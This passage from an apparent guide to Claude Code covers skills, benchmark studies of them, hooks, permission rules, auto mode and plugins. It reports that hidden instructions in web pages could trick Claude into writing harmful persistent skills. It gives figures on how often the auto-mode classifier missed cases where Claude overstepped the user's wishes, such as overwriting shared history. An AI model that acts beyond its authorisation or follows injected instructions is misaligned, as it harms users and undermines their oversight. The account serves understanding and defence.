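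A web page or document with hidden instructions could also trick Claude into writing a harmful skill, which would still be there the next day. Presumably for this reason, Anthropic stopped commands run in Claude Code's sandbox, a restricted environment, from writing to the skills folder on 10 February.

### The complaint about canned prompts

All this left many users unsure which mechanism to choose. Later in 2026, in the Hacker News thread *Claude Code as a Daily Driver*, one of them counted five ways to have Claude review code: a command, a skill, a subagent, a plugin (the usual way to distribute the other three), or simply asking. The user considered these "all just variations of 'insert a canned prompt'" and thought asking worked about as well in most situations.

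This is right about what the model receives. A skill gives Claude no ability that the user couldn't give it by pasting the same text and files into the conversation, so someone who reviews code twice a year is better off just asking for a review. But Claude Code, unlike the model, handles the mechanisms differently, and a pasted prompt can't reproduce all of that.

Isolation is the largest difference. Another participant in the thread pointed out that a reviewing subagent does not share the assumptions of the session that wrote the code, so it may catch problems that session missed, as a colleague might. It can also be cheaper, since the cost of each pass grows with the length of the conversation. However, the main session receives only the findings and may have to work out again how a bug arises. The original critic replied that a user could get the same effect by opening a new conversation,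 pasting in the prompt and copying the answer back. That is true, but the user has to be present to do it.

A prompt can't impose tool limits, but Claude Code enforces a subagent's tool list just as it enforces permission rules. A skill's `allowed-tools` line looks similar, but it lets Claude use the listed tools without asking the user first and doesn't restrict any tools, so users can easily get this wrong. Anthropic warns that this line can give a skill broad access, and advises users to check it in any repository they did not write. A separate line, `disallowed-tools`, removes tools while the skill is active, at least as of late 2026.

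The third difference is that skills trigger automatically. A user has to remember that a canned prompt exists, but Claude checks each request against the skills' descriptions. This is of little use to a single expert with five favourite prompts, but it helps a team more, because the person changing the prices may not know that anyone wrote down the rules.

So the critic makes a good case about the number of mechanisms, but a weaker one that they are the same. Anthropic had already begun to reduce the number on 9 January, when it merged slash commands and skills, "simplifying the mental model with no change in behavior". *Extend Claude with Skills* (2026), an unofficial copy of Anthropic's guide from 29 January, already describes custom commands as part of skills. By 27 January, Anthropic's changelog also described the `/commit-push-pr` command as a skill, which could now post a link to the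 new pull request in Slack.

As of late 2026, `.claude/commands/deploy.md` and `.claude/skills/deploy/SKILL.md` both create `/deploy`, and the skill takes precedence if both exist. Old command files still work, but only a skill has a folder for scripts and reference documents. If a personal and a project skill share a name, the personal one runs, whereas project settings override personal ones.

Subagents remain separate, although `context: fork` has made that distinction less clear too. In practice, users now mostly choose between adding text to the current conversation and using it to start a new one.

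### Controlled tests of skills

The January posts show what people built, but not how the same work would have gone without it. Li and colleagues counted about 37,000 public skills in January and some 2 million by the end of April, including skills that appeared in more than one catalogue. Two large experiments from 2026 ran the same tasks with and without skills, and their results seem at first to contradict each other.

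Li and colleagues assembled 87 tasks from eight fields, from hydrology to financial filings, and paired them with skills that people had selected or written for that kind of work. They ran 18 combinations of model and agent program three times on each task, leaving the agent to find the right skill by itself, and used automatic tests to decide whether each attempt passed. With the skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 went from 43.0% to 61.2%, and none of the 18 combinations got worse.

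In *SWE-Skills-Bench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 98 coding skills from a public marketplace and had a model write ten tasks for each, set in a real code repository. They loaded each skill by name, so the results didn't depend on the model noticing it. They ran Codex with two models, and Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 and with Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model. On average, the code passed 76.6% of checks without the skill and 76.9% with it. In Claude Code, the gain was 0.3 percentage points with Haiku and 0.6 with Kimi.

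Much of the gap probably comes from how each group chose its tasks and skills. Li and colleagues rejected proposed tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference. That is sensible for comparing agents, but it means their 16.6-point gain describes tasks on which skills were already known to matter. Han and colleagues had no such filter. Their skills also mostly covered popular programming tools that models already know well, and their task descriptions spelled out what the finished code had to do, which left less for a skill to add. Li and colleagues' results by field are consistent with this, with a gain of 28.8 points in natural science and 11.6 in software engineering.

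The expected benefit of installing a popular coding skill from a marketplace is therefore close to zero, but it could be large for a skill that covers a specialised procedure the model is unlikely to know.

The individual cases in Han and colleagues' study are more useful than the average. The researchers labelled four of the 98 skills helpful and two harmful. Chance alone could produce up to five such labels even if none of the skills had any effect, so most of the six deserve little weight. Two had effects too large and consistent to dismiss. A skill for Viper, a library that reads a program's configuration, raised scores by 17.7 points. The agent was expected to use the library, and did so in all 40 runs with the skill but in only 20 of the 40 without it. In the other 20, it mostly wrote its own substitute, which passed its own tests but failed the researchers'. The skill's effect resembles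 that of mentioning `uv` in CLAUDE.md. A skill about asyncio, Python's system for running tasks concurrently, lowered scores by 17 points, with a drop in all four setups.

A third skill shows how relevant advice can do harm. One task asked for four workflow files in a folder named `ci/`. The skill contained a template for almost exactly that kind of file, but with a different location. Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 passed all 16 checks without the skill. With it, Claude Code copied the template's location and failed 14 of the checks because the files were in the wrong place. Among the 118 worst drops in the study, a third of the runs with the skill failed checks for a missing or misplaced file, while none of the matching runs without it did. Han and colleagues conclude that a skill should describe a procedure and avoid fixed paths and values, at least where a task might need different ones.

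They also argue that a skill's value depends on the agent and model, because 40 of the 98 skills helped in one agent program and hurt in the other with the same model. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they ran each task only once per condition. If most skills do nothing, random variation will push many of them up in one program and down in the other. Their best support is one case, a skill for the testing tool Vitest. It raised the score of Codex with a small model by 41 points, because that model often failed to install the tool before submitting its code. The other three setups nearly always installed it without the skill and showed no reliable gain.

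Length seems to matter more for skills than it did for CLAUDE.md in the studies in the previous section. Li and colleagues found that compact and standard-length skills raised pass rates by 19.0 and 21.5 points, while comprehensive ones raised them by 0.7. Tasks with four or more skills gained about half as much as tasks with two or three. These figures seem to compare different tasks, so the gains may be smaller because harder tasks came with more documentation.

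Only the first version of the benchmark, from February, seems to have covered Opus 4.5, the model behind the January surge. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on skills, reports that the much smaller Haiku 4.5 with skills outperformed Opus 4.5 without them on the benchmark's specialised tasks, passing 27.7% compared with 22.0%.

The evidence most relevant to the Nano Banana and continuous-learning skills comes from Li and colleagues, who had three agents write their own skills before each task, using Anthropic's skill for creating skills, and then solve the task with only those skills. All three did worse than with no skills. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 scored 8.1 points lower, whereas human-selected skills had raised its score by 18.2 points. Sometimes the agent never found the skill it had written, sometimes writing the skill took effort away from the task, and sometimes the skill contained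 confidently worded but wrong instructions.

The experiment does not show that Brown or Chen wasted time, because its agents had to write down a procedure before carrying it out and could only record information already in the model. Brown's skill gave Claude access to a service it otherwise lacked, and he could see at once whether it produced a picture. A continuous-learning skill is meant to record what Claude has just learned by doing the work, which should go better, but the experiment did not test this.

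Neither experiment reproduced a Claude Code user's usual setup, with assorted skills installed and notes left over from earlier sessions. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), a benchmark from the University of Oxford, is designed to test both conditions. Its November version describes the method and the first tasks, in materials science and biology, but gives no results.

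## Hooks and permission rules

The model can fail to follow an instruction in CLAUDE.md or a skill. Claude Code itself, not the model, applies hooks and permission rules, so they suit anything that has to happen every time.

Claude Code runs a hook whenever its event occurs, such as a file edit, but this doesn't guarantee the result the user wants. The hook's command can contain a mistake, and the event the user picked may not cover every case.

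### Cherny's formatting hook

A formatter is a program that gives code a uniform layout without changing what the code does. In his thread of 2 January, Boris Cherny wrote that Claude usually formats code well by itself. His team uses a hook for the last 10%, which could otherwise fail the automated checks that run after upload. The hook is a few lines in the settings file:

```
{
  "hooks": {
    "PostToolUse": [
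      {
        "matcher": "Write|Edit",
        "hooks": [
          { "type": "command", "command": "bun run format || true" }
        ]
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

Here `bun run format` starts the project's formatter. Suppose Claude edits a file called `booking.ts`:

1. The model requests the edit and Claude Code makes it. This triggers the event `PostToolUse`, which occurs after a tool succeeds.
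2. Claude Code compares the tool's name, Edit, with the matcher `Write|Edit`. They match, so the hook runs. After a search or a test run it would not.
3. Claude Code starts the command and passes it a description of the action, including the tool's name and the path of the edited file. Cherny's command ignores this, but another hook could use it to format only the file that changed.
4. The formatter rewrites the file and ends with an exit code, the number by which a program reports success or failure. The `|| true` turns any failure into a success, so a formatter that crashes doesn't interrupt Claude.
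5. The loop continues.

The hook needs no instruction in the context window and no extra pass through the loop. It misses files that Claude changes with a shell command, because Claude Code treats those changes as Bash uses. This hardly matters if the formatter covers the whole project, since it will format those files after the next ordinary edit.

Anthropic's *Claude Code power user customization* explains that hooks run with the user's own permissions. A hook in a stranger's repository therefore deserves as much suspicion as any other program from a stranger.

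### Hooks before, after and at the end of the work

Three events matter most for controlling what Claude does, and all three existed in January. The hook's exit code determines what happens next:

| Event | When it occurs | Exit code 0 | Exit code 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `PreToolUse` | Before a tool runs | The action goes on to the usual permission check | Claude Code blocks the action and gives Claude the reason |
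| `PostToolUse` | After a tool succeeds | The loop continues | Claude receives the hook's error message |
| `Stop` | When Claude is about to finish | Claude stops | Claude keeps working, guided by the hook's message |

By late 2026, Anthropic's *Hooks reference* listed 33 events, many of them for narrow occasions such as a change of model.

Of the three hooks in the table, only `PreToolUse` can prevent an action. Anthropic's example is a script that blocks `rm -rf`, a command that deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. If Claude requests `rm -rf /tmp/build`, Claude Code first passes the command to the script. The script finds `rm -rf` and returns "deny" with a reason. Claude Code then blocks the deletion and shows Claude the reason. If the script doesn't find `rm -rf`, it exits without returning a decision, and the command still has to pass the permission check.

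A `PostToolUse` hook runs too late to block anything, but its message can lead Claude to fix a mistake while still working on the file. alteredcraft's *Hook Events* gives the example of running ruff, a Python code checker, after every edit to a Python file. If ruff finds a problem, Claude receives the error and can correct it at once.

A `Stop` hook can run the tests when Claude is about to finish and send Claude back to work if they fail, so Claude's judgment alone doesn't determine when the work is done. Some users relied on this in long unattended runs.

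Most programs report failure with exit code 1, but a hook that exits with 1 doesn't block anything. Crosley calls this "the single biggest hook footgun" in *Claude Code Hooks Explained*. A safety hook with a bug will therefore usually let everything through. By late 2026, users could set a hook to block the action when the hook itself fails.

### How permission rules combine

A permission rule names a tool and usually a pattern for what the tool is about to do. These three rules all concern git, the program that records and uploads changes to code:

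```
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Bash(git *)"],
    "ask": ["Bash(git commit *)"],
    "deny": ["Bash(git push *)"]
  }
}
```

A command can match more than one of these patterns, so it matters which rules Claude Code checks first. According to third-party notes on Mintlify, a documentation host, it checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules. With the settings above, `git status` runs without a prompt, `git commit -m "Fix price"` prompts the user, and Claude Code blocks `git push origin main`. The order of the rules in the file makes no difference, and a personal allow rule can't undo a team's deny rule.

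If no rule matches, the outcome depends on the session's permission mode. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes six as of late 2026, of which only auto mode is newer than January:

| Mode | What Claude Code does with an action that no rule covers |
|---|---|
| Manual (`default`) | Allows reading in the project and harmless commands, and asks about most other actions |
| `acceptEdits` | Also allows file edits and common file commands, including deletion, inside the project |
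| `plan` | Lets Claude investigate and propose a plan, and normally blocks edits until the user approves it |
| `dontAsk` | Refuses anything that would otherwise cause a prompt |
| `bypassPermissions` | Allows nearly everything |
| `auto` | Has a second model, the classifier, review risky actions |

The flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions` starts a session in `bypassPermissions`. Deny rules still apply there, at least as of late 2026.

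### What users did about prompts in January

In January, Claude Code's standard mode prompted for approval before every file edit and most commands, and users disagreed about how many of these prompts to keep.

For ordinary work, Cherny kept the prompts but reduced their number by using the `/permissions` command to approve common commands that he knew were safe. He shared the list with his team through the project's settings. A new command still causes prompts until somebody adds it to the list. For very long tasks he used either `dontAsk` or, inside a sandbox, `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. Both avoid prompts, but `dontAsk` refuses any action nobody has approved, so Claude may leave part of the task undone, while `--dangerously-skip-permissions` runs it.

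Petr Baudis started from the other end. He proposed allowing all commands except a few risky ones, which Claude Code would still ask about. He used a different notation, but a rough equivalent in Claude Code's settings is:

```
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Bash"],
    "ask": ["Bash(rm *)", "Bash(git *)", "Bash(curl *)"]
  }
}
```

The first of these commands deletes files, and `curl` exchanges data with other computers. The arrangement works because ask rules take priority over allow rules. Mowshowitz thought a version of it made sense for most uses if the model isn't actively trying to get around the rules, because most serious problems involve one of those three commands. He also expected prompts for every `git` command to become tiresome quickly.

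The main objection to both lists is that a rule allowing a command by name can permit more than its author intended. This objection is stronger for Baudis's list, because anything he didn't think of runs without a prompt, while a command missing from Cherny's list only causes an extra prompt.

Many of Mowshowitz's readers were content to switch off permission prompts for personal use. Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Codes #3* that withholding access from Claude slows work down a lot, and that Claude had become much less likely to wreck something by accident. He acknowledged other dangers, including prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the model in a web page or file, but thought the benefits clearly outweighed the risks for an individual. This is reasonable for someone with good backups and little confidential material on their machine. It is harder to defend on a work computer,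 where the damage would also affect colleagues and customers.

One user wished for a flag that would skip every permission prompt except those for `rm`. Daniel San responded with a hook that blocks file deletion and installs with one command, and told anyone who had switched prompts off to "ALWAYS use this hook". It can work in that mode because Claude Code still runs `PreToolUse` hooks when prompts are off. Mowshowitz was trying a similar hook with broad permissions, and expected to move towards skipping prompts completely.

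San's hook guards against accidental file deletion, the accident people feared most, and rarely interrupts the user. It stops only the deletions its author anticipated. It doesn't prevent a leaked password or a faulty change to a live database, which can be worse than losing files that exist elsewhere.

### Too many prompts, or too little review

Three months earlier, Willison (2025) wrote in *Living dangerously with Claude* that he got enormous value from running coding agents with as few restrictions as possible, but was deeply concerned about the risks.

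Prompts reduce those risks only if people read them. One user complained that Claude Code asked for permission about a hundred times an hour and admitted approving requests without looking closely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of prompts. Most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would accept them too, so that rate alone doesn't prove carelessness.

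Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later, more direct test with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding tasks without knowing which part of their behaviour was under study. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

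The testers were in a practice environment with nothing of their own to lose, so people probably do better on their own computers. The decline over the session is harder to attribute to the setting and looks like fatigue. If so, Cherny's list of safe commands saves time and also makes users more likely to read the remaining prompts, because there are fewer of them.

In a sandbox, the operating system limits which files and network addresses a command can reach, so a harmful command does less damage even if the user approved it. Some users went further and ran Claude Code itself in a container, an isolated environment holding only the files they chose, with permission prompts turned off. Anthropic recommends `bypassPermissions` only in isolated environments like these.

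The disadvantage of a sandbox is that it takes work to set up. The user must configure each new capability and open a gap in the isolation for any task that needs the network or another part of the machine. Mowshowitz gave this extra work as the reason many people, including him, wanted to avoid virtual machines (simulated computers that isolate programs even more strongly). A sandbox also can't protect whatever Claude needs for the task. In Claude Code's own sandbox, for example, a command can still delete the project folder, so the user needs a copy elsewhere.

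### Auto mode

Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro, used a hook to build another solution. According to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), the hook sent each pending action to a small model. The model approved the routine 90%, and the hook passed anything sensitive to a person through Slack. Zhou abandoned the project when Anthropic released auto mode, which works similarly.

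Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode on 24 March as a preview for Team customers, and Anthropic made it available to everyone on 10 July. It became the default for new sessions on most subscription plans on 14 August. Since version 2.1.283, it has been the built-in starting mode for terminal sessions on every plan. Auto mode doesn't support Opus 4.5, the model that users were excited about in January.

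In auto mode, Claude Code handles an action in this order, with a few exceptions:

1. It applies the user's permission rules, but sets aside allow rules so broad that they would permit almost any command.
2. It allows actions that only read, and edits inside the project folder. Edits to a few protected files, such as Claude Code's own settings, still need review.
3. It sends everything else to the classifier, mainly shell commands and network requests.
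4. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and usually tries a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier checks whether the action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. It reads the user's messages, CLAUDE.md and the actions Claude has requested, but not Claude's explanations, so those can't influence its decision. It also doesn't read the contents of files or web pages, which keeps instructions hidden there from reaching it directly.

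Cherny's narrow approvals from January still work under this change, and San's hook can still block a deletion before it runs. Baudis's three ask rules still cause prompts, but Claude Code sets aside his blanket permission, and the classifier reviews the commands it covered. People who had switched prompts off gain the most, since they get a check on risky actions with few interruptions. By the middle of 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off, in `bypassPermissions` mode.

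However, auto mode gives the decision back to a model, which can be wrong. In Anthropic's first published tests, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees, but it let through 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user, for example by taking "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the history of a shared project.

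The August study is more favourable to auto mode, which blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. It blocked 800 that a tester approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that it allowed. The commands were meant to be obviously dangerous, which may be why the classifier did so well. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic also found serious harm the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own modes, so differences in their work may explain some of that gap.

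Auto mode is probably safer than permission prompts for someone who has stopped reading them, and clearly safer than no checks at all. The evidence doesn't show that it is better than a careful person reviewing a few important actions, and Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

It is less clear how much auto mode helps against prompt injection. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, none of 720 attacks succeeded against its latest models in auto mode. But with permission prompts off and no classifier, attacks on those models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the models themselves resisted nearly all of them. Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode was better than constant permission prompts, but wanted more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection. He preferred to find ways to run agents without access to data or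 tools that could do harm.

Users who want a firm limit still need a deny rule. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that a user can type "don't push until I review" and the classifier will block pushes, but the limit is lost if compaction removes that message. The same sentence in CLAUDE.md lasts longer and guides both Claude and the classifier, though either model can still misjudge it. With a deny rule, Claude Code blocks the matching command before the classifier sees it. Nuro's engineers use deny rules for the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete whole folders, and leave the rest to auto mode. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto, turns auto mode off and checks each action himself when he works on live infrastructure.

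## Packaging and sharing extensions as plugins

A plugin is a folder that can hold hooks, skills, subagents and scripts, and Claude Code installs it as a unit. A user can share one hook by posting a few lines for others to paste into their settings, but this becomes awkward when the setup also includes two skills, a subagent and a script. Anthropic released plugins as a public beta on 9 October 2025. According to Anthropic's *Customize Claude Code with plugins*, users had been building increasingly powerful setups and wanted to share them with teammates and other users.

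### What a plugin contains

Suppose the developer of the village hall site takes on several more halls and wants the same tools for each. An invented plugin for this could have the following files:

```
hall-tools/
├── .claude-plugin/
│   └── plugin.json
├── skills/
│   └── change-prices/
│       ├── SKILL.md
│       └── rules.md
├── agents/
│   └── reviewer.md
├── hooks/
│   └── hooks.json
└── .mcp.json
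```

The manifest, `plugin.json`, gives the plugin's name and can add details such as a version number. The other files hold a skill, a subagent, some hooks and the configuration of an MCP server (a program that offers Claude outside tools), and look much the same as they would without a plugin. A common mistake, according to Anthropic's November 2025 reference, is to put the component folders inside `.claude-plugin` with the manifest, where Claude Code doesn't look for them.

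The plugin's name becomes a prefix, so the user types `/hall-tools:change-prices`, which prevents a clash with another skill of the same name. Claude Code copies the plugin into its own storage during installation, so a hook can't find the plugin's scripts by a fixed path. The hook instead uses the placeholder `${CLAUDE_PLUGIN_ROOT}`, which Claude Code replaces with the plugin's actual location.

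Plugins can now contain more than before. Their hooks could only run commands until version 2.1.0, released in January, added hooks that call a model. By early February, Anthropic's directory also had plugins for eleven language servers, which are programs that find errors and definitions in code.

An enabled plugin affects every session, even those that never use it. According to Anthropic's *Plugins overview*, from late 2026, the plugin's skill and subagent descriptions take up context on every turn, and its MCP servers run alongside the session. Anthropic suggested from the start that users turn plugins on only while they need them.

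### From a marketplace to first use

A marketplace is a catalogue, usually a code repository with a file called `marketplace.json`. The file gives each plugin's name and the place to fetch it from. Anyone can publish one, and the plugins themselves can be in the same repository or elsewhere. Claude HUD, which shows the state of a session, came from a repository that was also its own marketplace. The project's README, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Claude HUD* (2026), gives the January steps:

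1. The user types `/plugin marketplace add jarrodwatts/claude-hud`. Claude Code fetches the catalogue from that GitHub repository. It doesn't install anything yet.
2. The user types `/plugin install claude-hud`. Claude Code copies the plugin's files to the user's machine and records in the settings that the plugin is on.
3. The user types `/claude-hud:setup`, one of the plugin's own commands. This sets up the status line, the strip below the input box. The extra step was probably necessary because the status line was not among the things a plugin could configure by itself.
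4. The display appears without a restart.

Step 2 failed on some Linux machines because Claude Code couldn't move files from the temporary folder to a different file system. The README includes a workaround.

By November 2026, according to Anthropic, typing the install command in a session opened a page instead of installing the plugin immediately. The page usually lists the commands, subagents, skills, hooks and servers the plugin would add. For plugins in Anthropic's official marketplace, it can also show how many tokens the plugin adds to each message. The user then chooses whether to install the plugin for every project on the machine, for everyone who works on this project, or only for themselves in this project. Claude Code adds the official marketplace automatically the first time someone starts a session in a terminal, so users can skip step 1 for its plugins.

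### Plugin, copied file or shared folder

People shared extensions before plugins existed, by copying files or by putting them in a project's `.claude` folder. Both methods still work.

| | Copied files | A project's `.claude` folder | A plugin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the extension | Whoever copies it | Everyone who works on the project | Whoever installs it, in any project |
| How a new version arrives | The user copies the files again | With the project's code | Through the marketplace, automatically if the user turns that on |
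| What the user types | `/change-prices` | `/change-prices` | `/hall-tools:change-prices` |
| How to remove it | Delete each part | Edit the shared files | Disable or uninstall the plugin |

Copying usually works best for a single skill. The user can read the whole file first and adapt it freely, whereas updating an installed plugin may overwrite any changes the user has made to its files. Hooks and MCP servers are harder to copy because their configuration has to go into settings files that may already contain other entries.

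Anthropic recommends the `.claude` folder for personal workflows, quick experiments and anything specific to one project, and a plugin for extensions that people will share widely or reuse. Keeping an extension in the project folder also lets programmers update it together with the code. If a programmer renames the script that lists the village hall's prices, they can correct the skill in the same commit. A plugin in a separate repository would keep calling the script by its old name until somebody noticed.

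A team can list a plugin in its project's settings, but each member still has to install it. In April 2026, Claude Code prompted teammates to install the listed plugins after they trusted the project's folder. By November, the entry enabled the plugin for everyone but didn't download it, and each person had to run the install command once for every copy of the repository. Anyone who forgets goes without the plugin, so a hook that the whole team depends on is safer in the project's own settings file.

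According to Anthropic, Claude Code has loaded plugins directly from a `.claude/skills` folder since May 2026, so users no longer need a marketplace for their own plugins. Anthropic now suggests sharing a plugin with a few people by sending them the folder or a zip file.

### Claude HUD

Mowshowitz's "Claude Codes" listed several extensions he had recently seen, including the code-simplifier subagent and the four that follow.

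Jarrod Watts created the repository for Claude HUD on 2 January 2026. The name refers to a head-up display, and the plugin adds a few lines like these below the input box:

```
[Opus | Pro] █████░░░░░ 45% | hall-bookings git:(main) | 5h: 25%
✓ Read ×3 | ✓ Edit ×1
```

In this example the session has filled 45% of its context window, and the user has used a quarter of a five-hour allowance. Claude has read three files and edited one. Further lines show running subagents and progress through Claude's to-do list.

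Claude Code regularly runs the plugin's status line program and passes it session data, including the model and the number of tokens in use. The program also reads the transcript, the file in which Claude Code records the conversation, to find out which tools and subagents are running. It then prints a few lines of text, updated about every 300 milliseconds, which Claude Code shows to the user but doesn't send to the model.

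The most useful part became possible on 11 December, three weeks before Watts started, when Anthropic added context window information to the status line's data. This let him show the real figure instead of an estimate. On 13 January Anthropic added a ready-made percentage, so a very short script could show it.

Claude HUD required Claude Code 1.0.80 or later and either Node.js or Bun, two programs that run JavaScript. It showed the usage allowance only to people with a Claude subscription. The plugin warned of a full context window but did not empty it, so the user still had to act before compaction.

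Other people soon began working on it. In its second week, it had 37 pull requests and 25 reported issues, according to SourcePulse's *claude-hud*. It was still attracting attention months later and became by far the most popular of the four.

### Claude Canvas

Claude Canvas gives Claude a second area of the terminal where it can show the user interactive content. The developer dvdsgl created it on 6 January. The README, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Claude Canvas* (2026), called it an unsupported "proof of concept".

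It came with three displays: a calendar, a document editor and a flight booking screen with a seat map. SkillsCat's *canvas* reproduces the skill that tells Claude how to use them. For a request to find a time when Alice and Bob are both free, it works roughly like this:

1. Claude runs a command that names the calendar display and includes the two people's calendars as data.
2. The command uses tmux, a program that divides a terminal window into panes, to open the calendar beside the conversation.
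3. The user clicks a free slot.
4. The calendar program sends the choice back through a socket, a channel between programs on the same machine. Claude receives the time and can go on to write the invitation.

If the user closes the calendar without choosing, Claude receives a cancellation. Claude can also update an open display, for instance after finding another free afternoon.

This is a sensible way to handle choices that are tedious to describe, such as picking a seat or marking a paragraph for revision. But the calendar displays only the data Claude gives it, so Claude needs some other connection to find out when Alice is free. The user also has to work inside tmux, in a terminal that accepts mouse clicks, and needs Bun to run the displays.

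As of 23 January, the last recorded change to the repository was on 8 January, about 27 hours after it was created. SkillsCat's page, from around September, also dates the latest update to January. The author seems to have published the demonstration and then stopped updating it, which is consistent with the warning in the README.

### CallMe

CallMe phones the user when Claude finishes, gets stuck or needs a decision. A developer with the username ZeframLou created it around the start of January. Without it, someone who leaves Claude working on a long task may come back an hour later and find that Claude stopped after five minutes to ask a question.

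The plugin contains an MCP server that runs on the user's computer. *CallMe*, an online note about the plugin, describes its four tools, which let Claude start a call, continue it, speak without waiting for an answer and hang up. A typical call goes like this:

1. Claude requests the tool that starts a call and supplies an opening message, such as a question about which of two designs to use.
2. The server asks a telephone company, Telnyx or Twilio, to ring the user's number.
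3. OpenAI's speech service reads the message aloud. When the user replies, OpenAI's speech recognition turns the reply into text.
4. The server returns the text to Claude as the result of the tool request, and the loop continues.

Because the reply arrives as an ordinary tool result, Claude can search the web or read a file during the call before answering. The phone company reaches the server through ngrok, a service that gives a program on a private computer a public internet address.

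Using CallMe costs about three to four cents per minute of conversation. Setting it up takes some effort because it requires accounts and keys from a telephone company, OpenAI and ngrok. Someone who only wants to know that Claude has finished needs just a simple notification, which other free extensions provided. CallMe is most useful when the user can answer Claude's question aloud but can't easily type, for instance while out walking. Mowshowitz wrote that it was not for him.

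According to SourcePulse's *call-me*, the project had 2,594 stars in about May 2026 but had gained only 17 in the previous 30 days. Its code had last changed a month earlier, so the project had slowed but was not obviously abandoned.

### Claude Code Docs

Eric Buess's Claude Code Docs keeps a copy of Anthropic's Claude Code documentation on the user's machine. It is the oldest of the four, from around July 2025, and predates the plugin system. Its original version installed itself by adding a command and a hook to the user's setup.

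Claude often lacked information about Claude Code because many features were newer than its training data. One tool addressed this by keeping a copy of the documentation. When the user typed `/docs hooks`, a script printed the current page on hooks into the conversation, with a link to the official version. The command also had an option to list recent changes to the documentation, according to skills.sh's *docs*. Claudesmith Directory's *Claude Code Documentation Mirror*, which reproduces the README of version 0.3.3, says the project updated its copy every three hours.

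"Claude Codes" included it so that Claude could use the documentation to propose improvements to its own setup. Mowshowitz relayed a suggestion that most of the value came from discovering new hooks. This is plausible, because a user who keeps asking Claude to run the formatter may not know that a hook could do it, whereas Claude can find the right event in the documentation and write the hook. Claude can't learn from the documentation whether the hook is worth having, so the user still has to judge that.

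The tool required little besides macOS or Linux, but Buess labelled it an early beta and warned of errors. *Use Claude Code Docs*, a short note from 2025, lists speed as the tool's first advantage, since Claude reads a local file instead of fetching a web page. The gain is modest, and Claude can read Anthropic's documentation online without the tool. The project later inspired an enhanced version by costiash, described in *Claude Code Documentation Tool*, which users can install as a plugin. It includes a skill that lets Claude consult the documentation without a command. By early February, Anthropic's directory also offered a plugin that examines a project and recommends hooks, skills and other extensions for it.

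### What stars and installs measure

GitHub stars are the only public measure available for all four projects:

| Extension | Created | GitHub stars |
|---|---|---|
| Claude HUD | 2 January 2026 | 1,951 on 12 January; 17,330 on 7 April |
| Claude Canvas | 6 January 2026 | 1,334 on 23 January; 1,509 around September |
| CallMe | Around January 2026 | 2,594 around May |
| Claude Code Docs | Around July 2025 | 795 around April |

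The star count for Claude Code Docs comes from SourcePulse. A star is a kind of bookmark that anyone with a GitHub account can give without installing anything, so it shows that people noticed a project and liked the idea, not necessarily that they used it. Claude Canvas, for example, gained another 175 stars between late January and about September, although its author had apparently stopped working on it after two days.

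Installs are somewhat better evidence, because somebody at least ran a command. Anthropic's plugin directory displayed these totals on 2 February 2026, among others:

| Plugin's purpose | Installs |
|---|---|
| Designing web pages that avoid a generic AI look | 141,226 |
| Looking up current documentation for programming libraries (Context7) | 93,538 |
| Reviewing pull requests with several subagents | 68,604 |
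| Connecting Claude to GitHub | 65,584 |
| Simplifying recently changed code | 50,966 |
| Repeating a task in a loop until it is complete | 49,856 |
| Committing code and opening pull requests | 42,189 |

The 47 plugins with a displayed install total had about 1.17 million installs combined, with a median of 12,680 per plugin. The ten most popular accounted for 57% of the total. None of the four extensions above was in the directory, so their star counts can't be compared directly with these install figures.

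The plugin for simplifying code matches the description of code-simplifier, which Anthropic's team had released only weeks earlier. Its 50,966 installs are a lot for such a short time, but someone who tried it twice and then stopped would add as much to that total as someone who ran it every day. One person may also install a plugin on several machines, and some plugins get more installs because they have a prominent place in the directory.

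Measuring continued use would require Anthropic to publish how many people still used each plugin a month after installing it. Claude Code does track something similar for individual users, and by late 2026 its list of installed plugins had a "Not used recently" group to help people find plugins that took up context for no benefit. Anthropic probably wouldn't have added this group if unused plugins were rare.

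### Curated lists and published setups

Many users found extensions through lists on GitHub. The best known, awesome-claude-code, had about 18,000 stars in February 2026, according to Track Awesome List's *Awesome Claude Code Overview*. The list grouped its entries into skills, workflows, tools, status lines, hooks, commands, CLAUDE.md files and a few other categories.

The list includes Britfix, which uses a hook to convert American spellings to British ones as Claude writes each file. In code, it changes only comments and documentation. TDD Guard blocks changes that violate test-driven development, a method in which programmers write the test before the code. Automatic loading doesn't always choose the right skill, so Claude Code Infrastructure Showcase uses hooks to make Claude's choice more reliable.

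The curated collection is less useful for choosing between similar extensions. It had two copies of the Claude Code documentation and five status line tools, and most of their descriptions were enthusiastic. The descriptions reflect the curator's impressions, not the results of a common test.

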